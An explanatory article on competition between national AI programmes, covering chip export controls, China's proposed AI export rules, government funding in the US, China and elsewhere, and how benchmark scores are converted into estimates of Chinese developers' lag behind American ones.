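# Competition between national AI programmes and the international spread of AI techniques and capital

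## What do states compete for in AI, and what crosses their borders?

Governments compete to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), while the techniques, chips, money and products behind it keep crossing their borders. The United States and China are the main rivals, but most of the strongest systems are built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. States therefore compete largely indirectly, by funding research, courting investors, helping their companies sell abroad and banning some of those sales. They have limited control over who uses the technology and where. A Chinese customer can use American chips in a Malaysian data centre, and someone in Germany can run a Chinese model on a local server without anybody in Beijing knowing.

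Newspapers often call the competition between states in AI a race. Strictly, a race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach a valuable goal first. Ordinary commercial or political rivalry need not be a race in this sense.

### What goes into a frontier model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, computers run the model on an enormous body of examples and adjust the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, which is called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they increasingly look for improvements at this stage. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Like training, it needs data centres, because a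 popular service has to answer a great many questions.

A *frontier developer* is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A follower's *lag* is how much later than the leader it reaches a given capability. A developer needs five things to be at the frontier.

*Compute* is the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply to train and run models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) FLOP in 2025. Data are the examples used in training, such as text, program code, images and records of how people use a service. Algorithms are the model designs and training procedures, and better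 ones achieve more with the same chips. Skilled people know which methods work at large scale, and much of that knowledge is unpublished. Money pays for all of this, usually well before there is any revenue from customers.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run and modify it. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Customers reach other models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which carries their requests to the developer's machines and returns the answers. A developer may publish the weights of one release and withhold those of the next. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families, but the journalists Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that the company had released the latest version of its flagship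 without the weights.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires access to the other model's answers but not its weights. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that American companies are trying to stop Chinese rivals from doing this. Distillation is one channel of *diffusion*, the spread of AI techniques and capabilities from one developer or country to another. Some authors also use "diffusion" for *adoption*, the spread of AI use through an economy, which can differ greatly from the spread of techniques and capabilities.

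### Three goals that go by one name

A government that aims to "lead in AI" may want the most capable model, the widest adoption, or control of the supply chain, and it can achieve one of these without the others.

Having the best technology is different from using it well, as radar in the Second World War shows. Ding and Dafoe (2021) recount in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that Germany had the more advanced sets early on, but its navy shared nothing with its air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers, but no fighters went up. The British had inferior equipment but built it into a working air defence system. A country could likewise own the world's best AI model and use it poorly, or make excellent use of a model that somebody else trained.

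Capability matters most to those who expect a decisive advantage from being first. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, attributes this view to Anthropic and many American supporters of strict controls, who think the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute as AI systems come closer to building their own successors. The note also gives the opposing view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, and his allies, whose argument is about the supply chain. They argue that tighter controls would hurry China towards self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Beijing appears to accept the premise of this argument but draw the opposite conclusion, since it forgoes some American chips to build up its own industry.

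A single shipment of chips to a Chinese company can serve one American goal and damage another. It spreads American technology and may prolong China's dependence on it, but it also helps a rival train better models. Official statements tend to promise both goals. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export rules, said it was committed to the "global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security, but did not say which comes first when the two conflict (BIS, 2026). China has the same difficulty. Its proposed export controls on AI would leave its companies free to sell access to their models abroad while the state oversees transfers of the underlying technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), this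 gives DeepSeek and Alibaba room to keep expanding.

### When is an asset "strategic"?

Governments justify most of these measures by calling something strategic, and the word often means little more than "important". Ding and Dafoe try to give it a definite sense. They propose a formula:

Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm or military service making the decision, so without state intervention that firm or service will invest too little or take too much risk. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership.

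Since the terms are multiplied, the product is zero if any term is zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it involves no externality that needs a government's attention. Publications in basic science are important and benefit many people who did not pay for them, but they benefit rival nations just as much, so the last term is zero.

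Ding and Dafoe then distinguish three ways an asset can pass the test. Each fits one of the inputs to AI particularly well but also fits at least one other.

The *cumulative-strategic logic* covers assets with high barriers to entry, where being early or large makes it easier to stay ahead. Ding and Dafoe's standard example is aircraft engines, where Chinese firms lagged behind the top producers even with state support. In AI the natural candidate is data. Ding and Dafoe describe a loop at platforms such as Facebook and Amazon, in which data improve the models, better models attract users, and users supply more data. A similar loop plausibly helps a frontier developer with a popular product, but distillation may limit this advantage by letting a follower learn, from the answers of the leader's model, part of what the leader learned from its users.

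Railways in nineteenth-century America illustrate the *infrastructure-strategic logic*. They raised productivity in other industries, and the railway companies could not collect payment for all of that benefit. Similarly, a better training algorithm can improve medicine, logistics and weapons, while its inventor captures only a fraction of the gain. Applied strictly, though, the formula gives an algorithm in a public paper high scores for importance and externality but a score close to zero for nationalization. The capacity to use the algorithm stays national. Ding and Dafoe point out that the benefits of many such technologies cluster geographically even when knowledge of them spreads.

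The *dependency-strategic logic* concerns supplies that have few substitutes and that an adversary could cut off. In the First World War, the British blockade kept Chilean nitrates, almost 80 per cent of world production, from German explosives makers. Compute is the obvious modern parallel, since only a small group of factories can make the most advanced chips, and a company that buys them abroad would suffer only part of the harm to its country if the supply stopped. Chips satisfy all three logics, which can conflict. American firms held about half the world market for chip-making machines when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell the machines to China exploits a dependency but may also give revenue and experience to European and Japanese competitors, helping them move ahead in a cumulative industry.

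Ding and Dafoe considered the infrastructure logic the most central to AI because they expected AI to resemble electricity, a general-purpose technology whose effects take decades and many further inventions to arrive. They complained that dependency received a disproportionate share of the attention. Much of the policy since then has concerned chips, which suggests that policymakers still focus heavily on dependency. But this focus may be more justified than Ding and Dafoe thought, because training runs have grown enormously since 2021, making chips, the one input that a few suppliers control, more important.

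The framework is a diagnostic aid and comes with no claim of proof that states which follow it grow richer or stronger. Its historical case, the American alarm over Japanese technology in the 1980s, illustrates the problems mislabelling can cause. One official measure included everything made by "high-tech industries", even cash registers and weighing scales, and showed a trade deficit of $17 billion over 1985–1988. A count of high-tech products showed a surplus of $3.5 billion. Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked an unglamorous company called Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed, until it announced in 1988 that it was closing.

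### Four flows, and how well a border stops them

*Techniques* are the hardest to hold back. They spread through papers, downloadable model weights, distillation and engineers who change jobs. A country that attracts a foreign engineer also benefits from an education that another country paid for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists AI's digital and hard-to-detect nature among the main differences between the two technologies. It also recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security.

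A government has a better chance of controlling techniques that are still inside a company. China's draft rules of October 2026 would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the rules exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption is realistic, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

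*Computing power* is easier to stop, at least in the form of chips, which are physical goods from few makers. Several of the proposals that Hatz reviews would govern chips much as treaties govern fissile material. States usually restrict them through *export controls*, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. The American rules set their thresholds for chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. Customs officers do not catch every illegal shipment. In early December 2026, Huang told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

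The greater difficulty is *remote access*, the use of chips in another country by renting their computing power instead of importing them. Because no commodity crosses the customer's border, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its rules did not cover the service, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The American rule of November 2026 puts duties on the suppliers of the chips and on the data centres that hold them, including foreign ones. WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's legal authority.

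*Capital* generally comes from an identifiable investor. A buyer has to sign for a controlling stake in a company, and a government can require approval first. China's draft came with an interim duty, already in force, to register any transaction that transfers ownership or actual control of the listed technologies to an entity abroad. Smaller stakes held through investment funds are harder to trace. Some of the largest foreign backers may also be *sovereign investors*, which are funds or companies that a state controls or that invest on its behalf. Refusing their money is a diplomatic decision as well as a financial one, and a government short of data centres may not want to refuse it.

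*Products* include apps, paid access to models, and whole data centres sold abroad. When a model runs on its developer's own machines, the developer can quickly cut off foreign customers, and a government can order it to. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) mentions brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the US official Jacob Helberg described as a way to keep infrastructure safe. Chinese authorities discussed restrictions of their own with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited by AsiaOne, but their October draft exempts access through APIs and apps. Governments mostly want these exports, but product sales are hard to separate from the spread of techniques, because paying customers could use any answer they receive for distillation.

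### Chronology, 2017–2026

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- **October 2018:** The US Treasury begins a pilot programme of closer scrutiny for foreign investment in "critical technologies".
- **October 2022:** Washington introduces export controls on advanced chips for China.
- **November 2023:** The United States extends its licence requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they take delivery, a date given in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
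- **January 2025:** BIS issues the "AI Diffusion Rule", a broader framework for chip exports. DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce certain new requirements of that rule.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents.
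- **September 2026:** The United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI.
- **16 October 2026:** China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies.
- **15 November 2026:** BIS announces its rule on remote access, which takes effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- **3 December 2026:** China's controls are still a proposal in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), after a consultation that ran until 15 November.

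## What do the national AI programmes do?

A national AI programme is usually a strategy document backed by subsidies, research grants, purchases, permits and rules. The sums that officials announce are hard to compare because a total may combine new money with grants that an agency would have made anyway, or with computing time that a company donates. A legislature then has to approve the money and an agency has to spend it, so a government can end up spending much less than it announced.

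### The United States

American policy assumes that private companies will build the best models if the government removes obstacles. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, sets the goal of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its three parts cover innovation, domestic infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. The text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, consists mainly of instructions to federal agencies. The White House budget office is to find and repeal regulations that slow AI down. Agencies that distribute AI funding are to consider giving less to states whose AI rules would make the money less effective. The administration also promises to speed up permits for chip factories and energy projects and to expand the electricity grid, arguing that American energy capacity has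 stagnated since the 1970s while China has built rapidly.

Most of the instructions in America's AI Action Plan name a responsible agency, but hardly any set a budget or a deadline. They also cover much more than frontier models. The plan describes the slow adoption of AI in large organisations, especially in health care, as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of good models, and it proposes regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies could try out tools quickly. It calls for strong American open-weight models for their "geostrategic value", but leaves each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. It also proposes that the government help create spot and forward markets for computing time, like those for commodities, because academics and start-ups cannot afford the long contracts that big data-centre operators demand.

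The Genesis Mission is a federally funded US programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. It is meant to do this by connecting the supercomputers, datasets and instruments of the department's 17 national laboratories on one platform, where scientists can use them with AI models. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, lists Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia among the partners and describes two new computing systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Discovery and Lux. The mission focuses on using AI as a tool for physics, materials and medicine, and leaves the training of general-purpose frontier models to the companies.

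In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for a science cloud, a consortium for AI models and related projects, and in March 2026 it offered another $293 million to teams working on more than 20 scientific challenges. By July the announced total had passed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That figure includes datasets and research facilities as well as awards from more than 15 agencies, so it is not all new cash. Companies have pledged a further $2.5 billion, largely as computing power and access to their models.

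The administration asked for $1.2 billion in the 2027 budget for AI supercomputers under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in late November 2026 that both chambers of Congress had rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would cap funding for Genesis work across three offices at roughly $467.8 million. For now, a temporary measure keeps the Energy Department's spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". In the spring, FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reported that the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, could not say how much it needs in total.

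It is also doubtful whether the administration wanted to spend more on science overall. Its 2027 budget request proposed cutting the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 13 per cent, to $7.1 billion. It also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The cut to the foundation alone is four times the $1.2 billion for supercomputers. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, told Liu that he welcomed the Genesis awards but worried about the proposed cuts, because the foundation had for decades funded research that led to today's AI. Gil denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang. But the budget request is much clearer evidence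 of a plan to redirect research towards AI than of a plan to expand research.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the mission's first year. This figure shows that officials can select projects and make awards, but not whether scientists have become more productive. One year is also too short to judge a ten-year goal.

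In autumn 2026 the administration introduced a new name for AI and a new coordinating body. An executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The White House presented a voluntary accord with leading AI companies the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with the companies rather than regulating them.

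On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump said it would coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force is neither a regulator nor a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until around the end of January 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of government. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). His appointment gives the intelligence services a larger say, but until the report appears it is hard to tell what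 else the Force will change.

### China

China's government has been more specific about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, issued opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which is meant to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It set targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It also aims for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

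The State Council does not say what these percentages are percentages of, so the targets are less firm than they look. Seventy per cent of people, of companies and of devices sold would be very different achievements, and a loose definition could include every new phone with a built-in assistant. Under the "AI Plus" opinions, local governments are to use AI in public services and procurement, schools are to introduce AI tutors, and universities are encouraged to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. Under a related document for industry, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated into English by CSET), officials are to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The "AI Plus" opinions promise more fiscal support and "patient capital" but don't specify amounts.

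China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature passed in March 2026, presents AI as part of a contest between states. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government aims to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". It has promised "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the 2021 plan. Few of them come with a number. Ben Murphy, who edits translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, called the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" in the same forum. One of the plan's measurable targets is to raise the digital economy's share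 of national output to 12.5 per cent, as Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) notes, but much of that economy has little to do with frontier models.

China's programme is most concrete about compute. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the forum how the government hopes to get more work out of the chips the country already has. A national network is to pool computing power and send jobs to data centres with idle machines. Beijing is also restraining local officials, many of whom built data centres to meet their digital targets without checking that there was enough demand or electricity. It also wants state companies and agencies to move from their own small server rooms to large public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. Only about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, by one state-backed estimate, compared with roughly 60 per cent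 in the United States. Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research, which has become an engineering problem, but can reduce waste directly.

The state is nevertheless paying for chips too, mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which investors call the "Big Fund". Its third phase, registered in May 2024, has a capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together. The money is for the whole semiconductor industry, and shareholders pay it in over several years, so the figure measures commitments rather than spending. The five-year plan also adds demand for computing. According to the analyst Paul Triolo, also writing in the forum, it supports government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, and lower costs for small firms. Chinese banks had just begun to lend more to technology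 companies, and some were aiming to increase such loans by around 30 per cent.

Local governments had started earlier. Shanghai and other cities offer vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting compute. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. A data centre that runs on less efficient Chinese processors needs more electricity for the same work, so the subsidy covers some of the cost of switching to them.

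Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before Washington tightened its export rules in 2023, but in 2025 domestic chips had nearly 41 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. The American rules contributed to this change by removing much of the competition, but the Chinese government has clearly helped too. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required Chinese companies to obtain its approval before buying, and in April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that none had bought any. He attributed this to Beijing's wish to keep investment focused on its own industry.

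On 7 April 2026 China introduced regulations on industrial and supply-chain security that allow countermeasures when foreign governments impose "discriminatory restrictions", especially in critical technologies. Hu Xinyue, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that these were China's first administrative regulations devoted to the subject. She sees them as a legal basis for retaliation and expects Beijing to use its powers mainly for defence. She considers strong measures, such as limits on rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers depend on, more useful as bargaining chips than when imposed.

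The regulations' value to Beijing lies in deterrence, whereas the rest of the Chinese programme produces chips and models. A foreign government considering a new restriction now has to expect a response based in Chinese law. It is hard to tell whether this works, because a government that holds back may have other reasons for doing so.

### Europe, the rest of Asia and the Gulf

Other governments generally accept that they cannot match the two leaders in every area of AI. The European Union has concentrated on infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, public and private partners are to build up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, with support from a €20 billion investment facility. A first call for expressions of interest in 2025 brought 76 proposals, which do not commit anyone to build.

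Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 called for at least twenty times as much public research compute by 2030, and for "growth zones" where data centres get planning permission and electricity faster. The government later set aside £2 billion for the plan, including up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British companies. France relied more on private and foreign investors, who pledged most of the €109 billion that President Macron announced in February 2025. The country's plentiful nuclear electricity helped to attract them.

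India, Japan and South Korea put more emphasis on domestic models. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission rents out chips at subsidised prices and in 2025 chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large model for Indian languages. Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI up to fiscal 2030, and pays for computing time for Japanese model developers through its GENIAC programme. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national foundation model (a general model that others can adapt). It gives them state-funded chips and data, and plans to drop the weaker teams in successive rounds. Korea has the clearest test of results of the three, because its evaluators compare finished models.

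In the Gulf, national AI programmes and companies are hard to tell apart. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute publishes the open-weight Falcon models, some of them for Arabic. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company founded in May 2025 that builds data centres and an Arabic model called ALLaM. The two states also invest heavily abroad, including in American developers.

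| Country | Stated goal | Main instruments | Public money | Work favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Global dominance"; double scientific productivity in a decade | Fewer rules, faster permits, national laboratories | Over $5bn in agency pledges, partly in kind; Congress refused a $1.2bn request | Frontier models by companies; AI for science |
| China | Over 70% "penetration" of AI devices and agents by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Targets, purchasing, chip funds, local subsidies | 344bn yuan for the current chip fund; no total for "AI Plus" | Adoption; domestic chips |
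| European Union | Large-scale training capacity in Europe | Up to five gigafactories | €20bn facility planned | Infrastructure |
| United Kingdom | Twenty times more public research compute by 2030 | Growth zones, Sovereign AI Unit | £2bn for the plan | Research; British companies |
| France | A leading European location for AI | Sites and nuclear electricity for investors | Small beside €109bn of mostly private pledges | Data centres |
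| India | AI built in India for Indian needs | Subsidised chips, support for model builders | 10,372 crore rupees over five years | Indian languages |
| Japan | "Most AI-friendly country" | Chip subsidies, computing time for developers | Over ¥10tn to fiscal 2030, chips included | Chips; Japanese models |
| South Korea | One of the top three AI powers | Contest between model teams | 10.1tn won proposed for 2026 | Korean models |
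| United Arab Emirates | World leader in AI by 2031 | State research institute and companies | No comparable total | Open-weight and Arabic models; data centres |
| Saudi Arabia | Among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030 | State-owned company, Humain | No comparable total | Arabic models; data centres |

The amounts in the table cannot be ranked because they cover different years and different things. For example, Japan's includes chip factories, while India's is almost entirely for AI.

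### Public money beside private spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, almost $2 billion a day, the four companies would spend the $1.2 billion that the Department of Energy requested for its supercomputers in less than 15 hours, and the Senate committee's $467.8 million in less than six.

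Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, roughly $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, or one fortieth of the American figure. The American figure covers four companies, however, and their average is closer to ten times Alibaba's. Both totals also include spending on things other than frontier AI, such as ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Alibaba is also only one of several large Chinese investors. These corrections are small compared with the gap between private spending and the budget of a programme like Genesis.

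Public money matters more in chip manufacturing. The third phase of China's Big Fund, at 344 billion yuan, is nearly as large as Alibaba's three-year plan. The United States has funded factories on a similar scale, with $39 billion in manufacturing grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. A chip factory takes years to build and may never pay back its investors, but a country that depends on foreign suppliers has reasons to want one anyway. That benefit to the country is an externality in Ding and Dafoe's sense.

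### What a programme can change when companies pay

With capital this plentiful, an extra grant to a frontier developer would change little. But if a company has the money for a data centre and must wait years for a grid connection, an official who shortens the wait adds more compute than an ordinary research grant could buy. The American emphasis on permits and electricity therefore makes sense for a government that wants frontier scale. Its effect is harder to establish, because the companies were already expanding fast before July 2025 and nobody can observe what they would have built under the old rules.

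A state can also speed up the adoption of a technology by legally permitting its use, even if it doesn't have the first or best version. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points out in the DigiChina forum that driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but commercially in only six American ones, although American companies such as Waymo began testing years earlier. She attributes the difference to Chinese regulators, who set up limited zones for trials and then wrote rules on liability and insurance. The two countries differ in many other ways, so regulation may not explain all of it.

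Beijing deserves less credit than outsiders give it for some achievements. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese companies publish their weights for commercial reasons: Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. He adds that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. The dates support him, since the State Council endorsed open source in August 2025, after Alibaba and DeepSeek had released their models. Officials were therefore encouraging a practice that companies had already adopted on their own. Companies can also abandon the practice, as Alibaba did when it withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

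The Chinese state overrules commercial preference most visibly on chips. Graylin reports that it has pressed leading developers to adapt their models to domestic chips before release, and DeepSeek's model of April 2026 was its first optimised for Huawei's. This means extra work for developers on weaker hardware, and the state's restrictions on buying the H200 leave them with less compute than they could otherwise have had. The state is thus accepting slower progress at the frontier in order to build up a domestic chip industry. Official documents seldom mention this trade-off, so the purchase restrictions are better evidence of the state's priorities than slogans about self-reliance.

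The American and Chinese programmes overlap more than the usual contrast suggests, in which America pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) and China pursues practical uses. China's "AI Plus" directive stops short of pursuing AGI, according to an article in the South China Morning Post, but under the five-year plan officials are to "explore" its development. The American plan, meanwhile, covers adoption at length. Chorzempa finds the two plans strikingly similar in their emphasis on strategic competition and their support for open-source AI. In Chorzempa's view, the main difference is that the American government mostly tries to remove obstacles, while the Chinese government intervenes to secure the inputs. What each country's companies spend their money on probably explains more of the remaining contrast than the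 strategy documents do.

Governments with smaller budgets have the most influence where the market is too small to interest a frontier developer. A company in California may do little for a language with few paying customers, and a hospital or ministry may be unable to send its records to a foreign data centre. In these cases, a modest subsidy can produce something that would not otherwise exist. The risk is that the next foreign model will handle the language better simply because it is better overall. India's and South Korea's programmes will have to be judged by whether people choose the domestic models when foreign ones are also available, rather than by the number of chips subsidised or teams selected.

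## How far apart are the leading American and Chinese developers?

On most broad tests published in 2026, the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. The estimates vary because testers choose different tasks, compare different models and count from different dates. The gap can also be measured in test scores, months or computing power, and it can grow on one measure while staying the same on another.

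### From scores to months

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. The easiest way to compare two models is to subtract one's score from the other's, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent (CAISI 2026). On PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. The science test is now so easy for both models that it barely distinguishes them. Its questions are also public and may have been included in training data, while CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private.

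To combine many benchmarks, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It then estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

Probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI scales the results so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on a given task about 14 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, the formula gives V4 Pro a chance of about 7 per cent. This is an average across fields, and the science and programming scores show how much the gap can vary between them.

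A developer's lag can be measured as the number of months between the leaders first reaching a score and that developer matching it. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmarks into a single score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was nine points ahead at 60.

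How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leaders are improving:

Lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per year

A gap of 5 points equals a lag of four months when the frontier rises 15 points a year, and eight months when it rises 7.5. If the frontier speeds up from 7.5 to 15 points a year, a follower that stays four months behind goes from trailing by 2.5 points to trailing by 5. The capability gap can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays constant.

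The research organisation Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models on its own combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. At a rate of progress of 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months. The four-month figure is probably lower because the frontier moves in jumps. When a new model far exceeds the follower's level, the leader is counted as reaching that level only on the release date, although a smooth trend line would have crossed it earlier.

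The change from three months to four is small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI scored Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so their order is more certain than the interval suggests. Points from different editions of the index are also hard to compare. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a 7-point gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its May 2026 table puts those two models fewer than 3 points apart.

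### What the government testers found

CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind the leading American models, one of the longest estimates of the gap. The estimate draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own results had put it level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

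Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and worse on several that it left out, including PortBench and a non-public set of abstract puzzles. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which made it harder to pick tests that favoured American models. It also ran V4 Pro on servers it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the lower scores.

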